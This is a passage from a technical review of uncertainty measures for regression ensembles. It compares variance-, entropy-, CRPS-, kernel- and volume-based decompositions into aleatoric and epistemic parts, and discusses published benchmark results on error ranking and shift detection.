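Axiom 5 concerns noise that varies between inputs. Suppose a Gaussian's mean is known and its variance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The preprint's formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.0226 nats. Shifting the range to between 4 and 5, without changing its width, lowers this to 0.0010 nats. Bülte and colleagues find the fall counterintuitive because they think a shift towards higher variance should affect only aleatoric uncertainty.

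*Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) includes a similar axiom for classification. Its rationale is that epistemic uncertainty should measure how much is known, without mixing in the noise that this knowledge implies. Mutual information violates this version too. If two models put the chance of a late bus at 45% and 55%, their mutual information is 0.005 nats. If they put it at 5% and 15%, it is 0.014 nats, although the gap is still ten percentage points.

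The cause is the same as in regression. For a yes-or-no outcome with average probability μ, *Subjective Risk Decomposition* gives the leading term of mutual information as the variance of the predicted probabilities divided by 2μ(1 − μ). The noise variance of such an outcome is μ(1 − μ), so the formula again divides disagreement by noise. Moving towards a probability of 0 or 1 reduces the noise and raises the mutual information, whereas the shift in the Gaussian example increases the noise and lowers the mutual information.

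### The circularity objection

Bülte and colleagues conclude that variance meets more of the axioms than entropy does and is easier to interpret because it is never negative. Goring and colleagues object that axiom 3 orders distributions by variance, so variance-based measures are practically guaranteed to satisfy it. They add that variance cannot compare all distributions. For example, some Cauchy distributions are clearly more concentrated than others, but their tails are so heavy that their variance is undefined.

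The objection to axiom 3 is valid in principle but makes little difference for Gaussian ensembles. A Gaussian's entropy increases with its variance, so entropy satisfies the axiom just as variance does. The axiom also applies only when there is no uncertainty about the predictive distribution, which for an ensemble means that all members agree. It therefore doesn't determine how to average the noise when members disagree about it.

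Axiom 5 does more to favour variance. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* considers a family of disagreement measures that each use a convex function φ. Disagreement is the average of φ over the members' predictions minus φ at the average prediction. For a single number, two equally weighted predictions a + h and a − h have a disagreement of

½[φ(a + h) + φ(a − h)] − φ(a),

which is approximately ½h²φ″(a) when h is small. If shifting both predictions never changes this value, the second derivative φ″ must be the same everywhere, so φ is quadratic. With φ(a) = a², the disagreement is the variance of the predictions. Within this family, requiring invariance to shifts therefore amounts to choosing variance or a multiple of it.

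Goring and colleagues replace the variance-based order with one they call levelling. One distribution is a levelling of another if it results from moving probability from denser regions to less dense ones without reversing which regions are denser. Filling the gap between the two bus windows is an example. They adapt the axioms to this order and report that variance then fails axiom 2. Entropy still fails axiom 0, and both fail the strict version of axiom 4.

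The new order is closer to entropy than to ensemble spread, because levelling never lowers differential entropy and ignores the distance between regions. Goring and colleagues defend the order by proving that two distributions count as equally spread out exactly when they deviate equally from uniformity, under a large class of divergences and at every range of densities. But deviation from uniformity also ignores distance, so this defence will not persuade someone who cares about the six minutes between C's forecasts.

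Levelling also leaves some pairs unranked. Goring and colleagues give an example with two distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Beta(0.5, 0.5) puts most of its probability near the ends, and Beta(2, 2) puts most near the middle. Neither is a levelling of the other. Beta(0.5, 0.5) is more uncertain by variance (0.125 against 0.05), but Beta(2, 2) is more uncertain by entropy (−0.13 against −0.24 nats).

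Axiom 1 is also in dispute. Goring and colleagues agree that a fully certain belief should have zero epistemic uncertainty, but they allow other beliefs to have zero as well. Their measure is the volume of the region where the belief is most concentrated, which is zero for any finite set of points. An ensemble is such a set, so the measure would be zero however much the members disagreed, unless the points were first smoothed into a density. Spread and mutual information do not have this problem.

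Bülte and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of axioms is ambiguous, and they leave changes of scale for future work. An axiom requiring epistemic uncertainty to be the same for prices and log prices would favour mutual information and rule out spread. Counting the axioms each measure meets is therefore a weak basis for choosing between them. The individual results are more useful because they show which changes a measure will miss.

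### Four changes to a set of predictions

Fishkov and colleagues tested this kind of sensitivity directly. They started with a belief in which the mean is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and the variance between 1 and 2. They then made four separate changes:

1. They shifted the means to between 1 and 3.
2. They shifted the variances to between 2 and 3.
3. They widened the range of the means to between −2 and 2.
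4. They widened the range of the variances to between 0.5 and 2.5.

They report the direction of change for a wide set of measures. The measures in the next table also have exact formulas for their values.

| Measure | Original | Means shifted | Variances shifted | Means widened | Variances widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1.83 | 1.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 1.83 |
| Surrogate entropy | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.72 |
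| Average member variance | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Mean member entropy | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.87 | 1.61 | 1.58 |
| Spread variance | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Surrogate mutual information | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Expected pairwise KL divergence | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

Shifting all the means by the same amount changes none of the measures. Fishkov and colleagues consider this desirable, since a prediction should not count as more uncertain just because it is larger. Moving the means further apart raises every total and epistemic measure in the table and leaves both aleatoric measures unchanged.

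Spread-based and entropy-based measures respond differently to the two changes to the variances. When all the variances rise, the spread variance stays the same and the entropy-based epistemic measures fall. Fishkov and colleagues expected every measure to rise here, and they consider no change better than a fall. Axiom 5 requires the epistemic part to stay the same. Spread does better on this change by either standard.

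Entropy does better than spread when the range of the variances widens. Fishkov and colleagues expected total and epistemic uncertainty to rise and aleatoric uncertainty to stay the same. The entropy-based epistemic measures rise, but the spread variance, total variance and surrogate entropy do not change. The mean member entropy falls slightly.

Increasing the members' variances and moving their means further apart each raise the total variance to 2.83. You therefore cannot tell from the total variance alone whether an input has more noise or the members disagree more on it.

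### Rank correlations on real data

Fishkov and colleagues compared how their measures ordered inputs in their selective prediction datasets to find out how often such differences change a ranking in practice. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the number of input pairs that two measures put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Their measures come from four scoring rules, including squared error, which gives the variance-based measures, and the logarithmic score, which gives the entropy-based ones.

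Measures of total and aleatoric uncertainty were very highly correlated, and only the epistemic measures differed substantially. Some of this agreement is mathematically necessary. Measures that describe the ensemble with a single Gaussian were perfectly correlated across scoring rules because each is an increasing function of the same variance.

The rest of the agreement probably arises because noise makes up most of the total uncertainty. In the four controlled changes, the epistemic values were often much smaller than the aleatoric ones. If the same is true of most real inputs, any measure of total uncertainty mainly follows the predicted noise, as with the two buses. Epistemic measures leave the noise out or divide by it, so the orders they give can differ more.

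The results for the logarithmic score should be read with care, because Fishkov and colleagues treat two versions of each measure as equivalent. One version compares every pair of ensemble members, and the other compares each member with the mixture. For squared error, the pairwise epistemic measure is exactly twice the spread variance, so both versions order inputs the same way. For the logarithmic score, the two versions are the expected pairwise KL divergence and the mutual information, which order A and B differently.

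The two versions of total uncertainty can differ even more. Adding the mean member entropy to the expected pairwise KL divergence gives 2.42 for A, 3.18 for B and 899 for C, the reverse of their order by mixture entropy. The benchmark tables list identical scores for both versions, so the entropy results probably describe the pairwise measure. They are weaker evidence about exact mutual information and mixture entropy. When the members' disagreement is small compared with the noise, the mixture is close to a Gaussian, and its exact entropy should order inputs much as total variance does. The two orders are most likely to differ for inputs like C.

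## Variance and entropy as two cases of one scheme

Variance and differential entropy both follow from one recipe, which starts with a penalty for forecasts. A scoring rule S(P, y) gives the penalty for forecasting the distribution P when the outcome is y. If outcomes follow the distribution Q, the expected penalty S(P, Q) is the average of S(P, y) over Q. For a proper rule, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than Q itself. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the mathematics of these rules. Two quantities matter here:

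- The **generalized entropy**, H(Q) = S(Q, Q), is the lowest expected penalty that any forecast can achieve.
- The **divergence**, d(P, Q) = S(P, Q) − H(Q), is the excess penalty for forecasting P instead of Q. It is never negative if the rule is proper.

### From penalties to measures

The squared-error penalty is (y − m)², where m is the mean of the forecast. If outcomes have mean μ and variance σ², the expected penalty is σ² + (μ − m)². Its minimum is σ², reached when m = μ, so the generalized entropy is the variance and the divergence is the squared difference between the means. For the log score, −log p(y), where p is the forecast density, the minimum expected penalty is the differential entropy of the outcomes, and the excess over it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

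The split into aleatoric and epistemic parts also needs only one derivation. Write P̄ for the mixture. An outcome drawn from P̄ is equally likely to come from any member, so H(P̄) is the average over members of S(P̄, Pₘ). By the definition of the divergence, each of these terms equals H(Pₘ) + d(P̄, Pₘ). Therefore

H(P̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(Pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ d(P̄, Pₘ).

This scheme gives the law of total variance under squared error and the decomposition of the mixture entropy under the log score. Fishkov and colleagues based their regression measures on it.

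Squared error is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast with the right mean does equally well. B has no spread because its members differ only in ways that do not affect squared error. The log score is strictly proper, so any difference between members raises the mutual information.

Choosing between variance and entropy means choosing which errors count, because squared error and the log score penalize the same outcome differently. Under C's mixture, if the bus is on time, the squared error is 0 because the forecast mean is exactly right, but the log score is about 449 nats because both members assign almost no probability density to that outcome. If the bus is three minutes late, the squared error is 9 and the log score is −0.69 nats. Since nearly all of C's probability is close to three minutes early or late, its expected squared error (the variance) is large and its expected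 log score (the entropy) is small.

It seems natural to choose the scoring rule that matches the errors a user cares about. In classification, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) found that the rule should ideally match the task's loss in selective prediction, but this principle did not determine the best measure for every task. Mutual information was best at detecting shifted inputs, and a measure based on the zero-one loss, which counts only wrong answers, was best in active learning.

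### One law, two geometries

In July 2026, *Subjective Risk Decomposition* connected the two splits more closely. For a convex function φ, the Bregman divergence is the gap at a between φ and its tangent at b:

B(a, b) = φ(a) − φ(b) − φ′(b)(a − b).

With φ(a) = a², this is the squared distance (a − b)². For a yes-or-no outcome, φ(a) = a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a) gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two forecast probabilities. If the outcome is yes, then a = 1 and the divergence is −log b, the log loss of the forecast b. Squared loss and log loss therefore both measure the distance from the outcome to the forecast, using different choices of φ.

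The law of total variance holds in both. Let aₘ be member m's probability, ā the average over members, and Y the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Then

average of B(Y, ā) = average of B(Y, aₘ) + average of B(aₘ, ā).

The terms with φ′ average to zero, because Y has mean aₘ under member m and the aₘ have mean ā. The remaining terms cancel. The values below are for two members whose predicted chances of a late bus are 5% and 15%.

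| Loss | Total | Within members | Between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 0.0900 | 0.0875 | 0.0025 |
| Log loss (nats) | 0.325 | 0.311 | 0.014 |

The curvature of φ limits how differently variance and mutual information can rank inputs. If every member's probability lies between ε and 1 − ε, the mutual information is between 2 and 1/(2ε(1 − ε)) times the variance of the members' probabilities. For ε = 0.05, the upper factor is about 10.5, so if one input's variance is more than 5.3 times another's, its mutual information must also be higher.

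The result covers the entropy split for classification and the variance split for regression, but not the differential entropy of a regression ensemble. An outcome known with certainty has no density, so the log score is not a distance from the outcome to the forecast. Differential entropy can also be negative, unlike variance. The general split into average entropy and average divergence still holds.

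*Subjective Risk Decomposition* adds a third term called grounding, the divergence between the mixture and the true distribution. Under squared error, it is (μ̄ − μ)², the squared error of the ensemble mean μ̄ as an estimate of the true mean μ. Grounding contains the members' shared error, so it can't be detected from their outputs under any scoring rule.

### Measures from the CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a strictly proper rule that works with cumulative probabilities instead of densities. Let F(t) be the forecast probability that the bus is at most t minutes late. Then

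CRPS(P, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1[y ≤ t])² dt,

where 1[y ≤ t] is 1 if y ≤ t and 0 otherwise. Every threshold t poses a yes-or-no question, and the CRPS adds up the squared errors of the answers. The lowest expected squared error at one threshold is F(t)(1 − F(t)), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, so

H(P) = ∫ F(t)(1 − F(t)) dt.

The epistemic part is the variance of the members' probabilities at each threshold, added up the same way. The CRPS split is thus the law of total variance applied at every threshold. At one minute, both of B's members give a 50% chance of a later bus, but at three minutes their probabilities differ, which adds to the epistemic part.

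The integral equals half the average distance between two independent draws Y and Y′ from P, so H(P) = ½ E|Y − Y′|. This holds because the distance |Y − Y′| is the length of the range of thresholds between the draws, and a threshold t falls in that range with probability 2F(t)(1 − F(t)).

For Gaussian members this average is exact. The difference between a draw from member i and a draw from member j is Gaussian, with mean δ = μᵢ − μⱼ and variance τ² = σᵢ² + σⱼ². Its average absolute value is

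A(δ, τ) = 2τ φ(δ/τ) + δ [2Φ(δ/τ) − 1],

where φ and Φ are now the density and cumulative probability of the standard Gaussian. Two draws from the same member have δ = 0 and τ = σ√2, which gives H = σ/√π. The three measures are

- total = (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ A(μᵢ − μⱼ, √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),
- aleatoric = (1/(M√π)) Σₘ σₘ,
- epistemic = total − aleatoric.

Unlike the mixture entropy, these measures need no approximation, only M² evaluations of a known function.

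| CRPS measure, in minutes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.807 | 0.764 | 1.528 |
| Aleatoric | 0.564 | 0.705 | 0.056 |
| Epistemic | 0.243 | 0.059 | 1.472 |

All three parts are integrals of variances, so they are non-negative and satisfy the first axiom of Bülte and colleagues. They are in the target's units, so changing from minutes to seconds multiplies them by 60. Multiplying a total by √π gives the standard deviation of the Gaussian with the same generalized entropy, which is 1.43 minutes for A and 2.71 for C. The epistemic part is positive for B, unlike spread, and keeps growing as C's members move apart, unlike mutual information. It rises from 1.47 to 14.97 minutes when C's means change from ±3 to ±30.

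When the members predict the same noise and their means are close together, the epistemic part of the CRPS is approximately s²/(2√π σ). It divides the spread variance by σ, while mutual information divides it by σ². More predicted noise therefore lowers the CRPS value less than it lowers mutual information. Doubling A's variances reduces the CRPS value by about a quarter and mutual information by about two fifths. Spread and mutual information rank the rush-hour and late-evening buses in opposite orders, while the CRPS values for the two buses are nearly equal, at 0.27 and 0.24 minutes.

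As with squared error, comparing the ensemble members with each other in pairs, instead of with the mixture, exactly doubles the CRPS measure of epistemic uncertainty, so the ranking does not change.

The CRPS penalizes large errors less than either of the other rules does. If C is the forecast and the bus is ten minutes late, the penalty is 8.5 minutes under the CRPS, 100 under squared error and about 2,449 nats under the log score. Real World Data Science's *Choosing the right forecast* (2023) describes research by Bolin and Wallin showing that the log score is often not robust to outliers.

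Expressing the CRPS in the units of Y also has a drawback. Four times the noise means four times the CRPS, so noisy cases can dominate an average score. Bolin (2025) proposes a scaled CRPS for cases where the uncertainty varies. Its generalized entropy is 1 + ½ log E|Y − Y′|, which again contains a logarithm and can be negative. The scaled CRPS is not robust to outliers in general, and according to Real World Data Science, making it robust means giving up strict local scale invariance.

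### Choosing a kernel

The CRPS measures depend on outcomes only through the distance |y − y′|. Kernel scores replace this distance with another function ρ(y, y′), derived from a kernel, which measures how similar two outcomes are. The score of a forecast P is E ρ(X, y) − ½ E ρ(X, X′), where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and the generalized entropy of P is ½ E ρ(X, X′). Setting ρ to |y − y′| gives the CRPS. Setting it to (y − y′)² makes the entropy equal to the variance, because the expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. Differential entropy does not belong to this family, since it depends on the density and not on distances between outcomes.

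In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression*, Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026) use strictly proper kernel scores to build measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for one or more targets. They prove links between the kernel's properties and the measures' behaviour, including sensitivity to tails and response to shifted inputs.

A Gaussian kernel, for example, gives ρ(y, y′) = 1 − exp(−(y − y′)²/(2γ²)), which rises with distance but never exceeds 1. The width γ sets the distance at which ρ starts to level off. The table compares epistemic measures.

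| Epistemic measure | A | B | C | C with means ±30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread variance (square minutes) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 | 900 |
| CRPS (minutes) | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.47 | 14.97 |
| Gaussian kernel, γ = 1 minute | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With a narrow width, the measure levels off, as mutual information does. With a width much larger than any difference between outcomes, it is nearly proportional to the spread variance.

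An unbounded ρ still distinguishes very unfamiliar inputs from unfamiliar ones if the members' means keep moving apart, but one faulty network can dominate the result, as it can with spread. In the earlier example with three members, the CRPS epistemic measure is 4.19 minutes for predicted means of 0, 0 and 20, and 2.29 minutes for −6, 0 and 6. The Gaussian kernel with γ = 1 reverses the order, giving 0.13 and 0.19 respectively, because it hardly distinguishes a distance of 6 from one of 20.

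Bülte and colleagues tested their measures on structured targets, including spatial and functional data. They found that the measures worked well for detecting shifted inputs and for active learning, but that different kernels had different trade-offs, so they recommend choosing the kernel for the task.

Kernel measures also work for models that produce samples but no density, because they can be estimated by averaging ρ over pairs of draws. *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2024) had already derived a kernel-based variance and entropy for such models. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (Gruber, 2024) applies kernel scores to generated images, audio and text. The divergence associated with a kernel score is, up to a constant factor, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard statistic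 for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution.

### Measuring volume instead of risk

Some predictions, such as the mode (the single most likely value), have no suitable scoring rule. Goring and colleagues cite a proof that no loss function makes the mode the best prediction for every distribution. They conclude that measures based on expected penalties are poorly suited to predicting the mode, and in June 2026 they proposed an alternative called QUEST.

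QUEST starts from the smallest region that holds a fixed share of the probability, 1 − α. The size of this region, the α-volume, is a length when there is one target. The region can consist of separate pieces, so the empty space between two peaks does not count toward its size. The integrated volume averages the size over all values of α, so there is no need to choose one. The measures give these lengths, in minutes, for the three mixtures.

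| Share of probability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.10 | 1.19 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 4.57 | 5.13 | 0.66 |
| Integrated volume | 2.33 | 1.99 | 0.32 |

The choice of α can change a ranking. B has a sharper peak than A but longer tails, so the smallest region containing 50% of the probability is smaller for B than for A, but the smallest region containing 90% is larger. Integrated volume gives the same order as mixture entropy.

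This resemblance has a mathematical basis. Let p_α be the distribution restricted to the smallest region and rescaled, and u_α the uniform distribution on that region. The density of u_α is 1/V_α throughout, where V_α is the α-volume, so the average of −log u_α under p_α is log V_α. Hence

log V_α = h(p_α) + KL(p_α ‖ u_α).

The logarithm of the volume is the differential entropy of the density after its tails are trimmed, plus a term for how uneven the remaining density is. If the density is flat within the region, the volume equals the exponential of that entropy. The volume is never negative and has the target's units, but like entropy, it does not measure how far apart the likely values are, so moving C's means to ±30 leaves every C value in the table unchanged.

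Goring and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the volume for the true distribution, and epistemic uncertainty as the volume for the belief about the model's parameters. These volumes can have different units, so adding them would make no sense. Total uncertainty is instead the aleatoric volume multiplied by a penalty for being wrong, for example

total = V_α(true distribution) / (1 − D).

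Here D is the total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions, each restricted to its own smallest region. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two restricted distributions assign to the same event. D is 0 for a perfect prediction, and the total grows without limit as D approaches 1.

Goring and colleagues prove that the aleatoric and epistemic measures satisfy their revised axioms, although the α-volume satisfies only the weak form of axiom 4. The proof relies on a lemma that levelling a distribution never reduces its volume. Because the revised axioms rank distributions by levelling, axioms 2 and 3 follow almost immediately. The circularity objection they raise against variance therefore also applies to their own result.

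Total uncertainty fails even the weak form of axiom 4, which says that uncertainty must not fall when beliefs spread out around the same average. In Goring and colleagues' counterexample, the true distribution is a standard Gaussian, but the model puts all its probability on the wrong parameters, so total uncertainty is infinite. Spreading that probability to include the true parameters improves the prediction and lowers total uncertainty. Goring and colleagues argue that total uncertainty should fall when beliefs move closer to the truth, so they reject the axiom for this measure.

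### The QUEST experiments

The main experiment tested selective prediction of the mode on synthetic data from a Gaussian, a skewed distribution and a two-peaked mixture. The Gaussian and the two-peaked mixture had the same mean and variance at every input, so they could not be distinguished by variance alone. Goring and colleagues repeated each setup 20 times, with 1,000 training and 500 test points per run. Each of the ensemble's ten networks output a mixture of three Gaussians. The error was the log of the ratio of the true density at the true mode to the true density at the predicted mode.

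Integrated volume ranked the errors better than variance, entropy and random order on all three sources. The α-volume did no worse than variance or entropy, and beat variance on the two-peaked source. All the measures did poorly on the Gaussian source. Goring and colleagues attribute this to an unnecessarily complex ensemble. Another possible cause is that each Gaussian's mean was a straight-line function of the input, and three straight lines cannot closely follow the two full waves in the data.

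Every measure in these results used the true density, so the results do not show that integrated volume beats ensemble spread or mixture entropy. The variance measure combined the true variance with the squared error of the predicted mean, and the entropy measure combined the true entropy with the divergence from the truth to the prediction. These quantities are known only in simulations.

In a further test, Goring and colleagues replaced the true density with the ensemble member that had the highest likelihood. Integrated volume then fell behind on the Gaussian and skewed sources and kept only a slight lead on the two-peaked one, while the α-volume performed about as well as variance and entropy.

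For active learning, Goring and colleagues added a fourth dataset, in which a simulated agent has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Training started with 200 labelled examples and ended with 1,200, and the score was the distance between the predicted and true modes. The epistemic versions of QUEST performed about as well as variance and entropy. Only variance and entropy used the true density, because QUEST's epistemic measure depends on the belief alone. They suspect that QUEST would do relatively better if its competitors had to estimate that density, but leave this comparison for future work.

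## Evidence on error ranking and distribution shift

When a model is applied to unfamiliar data, an uncertainty measure can help detect the shift, rank the errors or estimate their size. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others.

Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) argued in *Shifts* for judging uncertainty estimates against the model's errors rather than by where the data came from. A model can be accurate on some shifted inputs and inaccurate on rare inputs from the training distribution, so splitting test data into shifted and unshifted inputs doesn't cleanly separate accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

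Fishkov and colleagues compared spread-based and entropy-based measures on the same ensembles. They tested how well the measures ranked errors on familiar data and detected shifts on unfamiliar data, but not how well they ranked errors after a shift.

### Ordering errors on familiar images

The selective prediction test used seven sets of images with numerical targets. In one, the target is the number of dots in a small greyscale image, and in another, the angle of an arrow. The other five come from Cityscapes, a collection of photographs of city streets. Fishkov and colleagues cut the photographs into crops of 224 × 224 pixels and had the networks predict how many pixels show street, building, sky, car or vegetation. Each ensemble had ten networks that output a mean and a variance. The ensembles used small convolutional networks for the dots and arrows and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer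 image network, for the photographs.

The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, reversed so that lower is better. The first four numeric columns are epistemic measures, one for each scoring rule. The squared-density entropy comes from the quadratic score.

| Target | Spread | CRPS | Expected pairwise KL divergence | Quadratic score | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.729 | 0.760 | 0.644 |
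| Arrow | 0.753 | 0.756 | 0.765 | 0.783 | 0.786 |
| Street | 0.238 | 0.295 | 0.479 | 0.896 | 0.209 |
| Building | 0.229 | 0.240 | 0.336 | 0.517 | 0.236 |
| Sky | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.045 |
| Car | 0.141 | 0.151 | 0.219 | 0.352 | 0.161 |
| Vegetation | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.195 | 0.217 | 0.210 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.339 | 0.397 | 0.514 | 0.327 |

Spread did better than the expected pairwise KL divergence on all seven targets, although the reported standard deviations overlap for arrows and vegetation. The street target alone accounts for almost half of the average gap, which shrinks from 0.072 to 0.043 without it.

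The results get steadily worse from spread to the quadratic score on every target, apart from one tie, probably because of how each measure treats noise. When the members predict the same noise σ and their means are close together, the four epistemic measures are proportional to s², s²/σ, s²/σ² and s²/σ³, where s is the spread. The ratio here uses squared error, which tends to be largest where the noise is largest, so dividing by a higher power of the noise moves the worst predictions further down the ranking.

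Suppose the ensemble predicts a standard deviation of 100 pixels for one crop, with a spread of 20, and 2,000 pixels for another, with a spread of 300. The expected pairwise KL divergence is 0.04 for the first crop and about 0.02 for the second. Ranking by divergence therefore withholds the first crop sooner, even though the expected squared error is about 400 times as large for the second. Divergence could do better under a score that measures errors relative to the noise.

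Spread and total variance had nearly the same average, but total variance was better for dots and street, and spread was better for the other five targets. The expected pairwise KL divergence also beat total variance for arrows and vegetation, although its average was much worse. A total measure based on the CRPS had the best average, 0.318, and spread was within about one standard deviation of it. Measures of aleatoric uncertainty alone did worse, with averages of 0.356 for mean member entropy and 0.357 for average member variance.

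### Which entropy the tables contain

The mixture entropy column is blank, and the mutual information column repeats the expected pairwise KL divergence scores on every dataset.

The results for squared error confirm that the repeated columns should be read with care. The pairwise version of total uncertainty takes one member as the forecast and another as the source of the outcome, then averages the expected squared error over all pairs, which gives the average member variance plus twice the spread variance. The version that compares each member with the mixture counts the spread variance only once, so it equals the total variance. The table gives both versions a score of 0.320 but gives total variance 0.327 under another heading, so the repeated columns seem to hold the pairwise measures.

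The score of 0.397 is therefore evidence about the expected pairwise KL divergence, not about exact mutual information. The surrogate mutual information did about equally badly, at 0.400. The tables include no results for exact mutual information, but it would probably have had the same difficulty with noisy images, since it is also proportional to s²/σ² when the members nearly agree.

The squared-error results also suggest a small improvement on total variance. Counting the spread variance twice lowered the ratio on all seven targets, but only from 0.327 to 0.320 on average. The log-score counterpart, mean member entropy plus the expected pairwise KL divergence, scored 0.323. A poor epistemic measure can therefore still contribute to a good total, because the total includes the noise that the epistemic measure divides out.

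### Detecting shifted images

To test shift detection, Fishkov and colleagues trained ten networks on pictures of four handwritten digits arranged in a square. The target is the four-digit number they form, read from top left to bottom right. The shifted pictures replace all four digits with photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), photographs of house numbers (SVHN), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or a mixture of these. In four other tests, a handwritten letter replaces only one digit. The table gives the AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance.

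| Replacement | Spread | Expected pairwise KL divergence | Total variance | Mean member entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.830 |
| House numbers | 0.987 | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.919 |
| Clothing | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.907 | 0.804 |
| Mixture | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.944 | 0.850 |
| Letter for the thousands digit | 0.903 | 0.922 | 0.796 | 0.709 |
| Letter for the hundreds digit | 0.589 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.533 |
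| Letter for the tens digit | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.549 | 0.534 |
| Letter for the units digit | 0.573 | 0.581 | 0.541 | 0.528 |
| Average | 0.820 | 0.827 | 0.777 | 0.713 |

Both epistemic measures beat total variance in every row, and total variance beat mean member entropy. The choice between epistemic and total uncertainty therefore mattered more than the choice between variance and entropy. The two epistemic averages differ by 0.007, which is less than their standard deviations (0.010 and 0.011). The expected pairwise KL divergence was ahead in six rows, tied in one and behind in one. Because both measures use the same ensembles, comparing them run by run could reveal a consistent difference that the separate standard deviations don't show.

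Spread is ahead only in the row for house numbers, which fits the explanation based on noise. Mean member entropy has an AUROC above 0.5 throughout, so the networks tend to predict more noise for shifted pictures, which lowers any measure that divides by the noise. This effect is strongest for house numbers. The two measures tie on the mixture, which has the second-highest AUROC for noise.

The averages combine four easy tests with three that are close to chance. A letter in the units position is as unlike the training data as one in the thousands position, but the units digit can change the number by at most 9. Fishkov and colleagues found that detection got worse as the replaced digit became less important. Both spread and the divergence depend on the members' outputs, so they can fail to detect a change in the input that hardly affects the output. Such a detection failure may do little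 harm to the ranking of errors, because the prediction may still be nearly right.

The surrogate mutual information had an average AUROC of 0.826, almost the same as that of the expected pairwise KL divergence. As in selective prediction, there is no separate result for exact mutual information.

### An earlier detection study

In 2020, Pequignot and colleagues used an entropy estimate to detect shifted inputs in nine tabular regression datasets. They created the shifted inputs by drawing each feature uniformly between its lowest and highest values in the data. Each value is then plausible, but the combination may never occur. In housing data, for example, this could produce a district with very large homes and very low prices nearby.

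For each input, the study drew 1,000 predictions from a model, left out the predicted noise and estimated the entropy of the draws from nearest-neighbour distances. This gives the entropy of the predicted means, not the mixture entropy. If the means at each input follow a Gaussian, this entropy ranks inputs exactly as spread does. The study is therefore closer to testing spread on a logarithmic scale than to testing mutual information.

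Pequignot and colleagues compared ways to train a model, using entropy as the measure throughout. They plotted the entropies of training, test and unfamiliar inputs instead of calculating an AUROC. Monte Carlo dropout did not separate the unfamiliar inputs from the others. Ensembles and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that often serves as a reference, separated them to some extent. The new method that Pequignot and colleagues proposed, which trains a network to generate the weights of other networks and encourages varied predictions, separated them most clearly.

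The comparison favours the new method, because its training objective encouraged varied predictions on inputs from the same uniform distribution as the test inputs. Still, the study gives a good reason for testing on unfamiliar data. On ordinary test data, the new method's errors and log scores were similar to or slightly better than those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and did not show the difference in how well the methods separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

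Fishkov and colleagues compared uncertainty measures on the same ensembles. In 2026, Bülte and colleagues proposed kernel scores that let the user choose how strongly an uncertainty measure responds to shifted inputs.

### Ordering errors after a shift

The weather task in *Shifts* includes true targets for its shifted data, so it can test whether predictions with higher uncertainty have larger errors. Yandex supplied 10 million records with 123 features from weather stations and forecasting models. The regression target is the air temperature two metres above the ground. The training data runs from September 2018 to early April 2019 and covers tropical, dry and mild temperate climates. The shifted evaluation data covers snow and polar climates from mid-May to early July 2019, so both the season and the climate differ from those in training.

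Malinin and colleagues trained ten models with CatBoost, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each model predicts a mean and a variance. The errors below are root mean squared errors in degrees Celsius.

| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, average | 1.60 | 2.60 |
| Ensemble | 1.52 | 2.37 |
| Spread implied by the errors | 0.50 | 1.07 |

If the single models are the ensemble's members, the last row follows from the ambiguity identity, and the spread variance is about 0.25 on familiar data and 1.14 on shifted data. The spread, which is the square root of this variance, therefore roughly doubled under the shift, while the ensemble's error rose by 56%. The spread was still less than half the error after the shift, partly because it does not include the noise.

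To score how well uncertainty ranks errors, Malinin and colleagues replaced predictions with the true values, starting with the most uncertain, and measured the area under the resulting error curve. The area can be smaller because the ranking is better or because the model's errors are smaller. This suits their aim of judging accuracy and uncertainty together, but it makes comparisons between different models harder to interpret. For a single fixed ensemble, only the ranking can change the area. In their main results for the ensemble, they rank predictions by total variance.

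A later study, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026), also ranks predictions by a total measure, the square root of total variance. It compares ordinary deep ensembles with BatchEnsemble, a design that needs fewer computing resources, in which all members share most of their weights and each has a few small vectors of its own. On two tabular regression datasets, the two kinds of ensemble ordered errors about equally well, and both did better than Monte Carlo dropout and a single network. The pattern was similar after a distribution shift.

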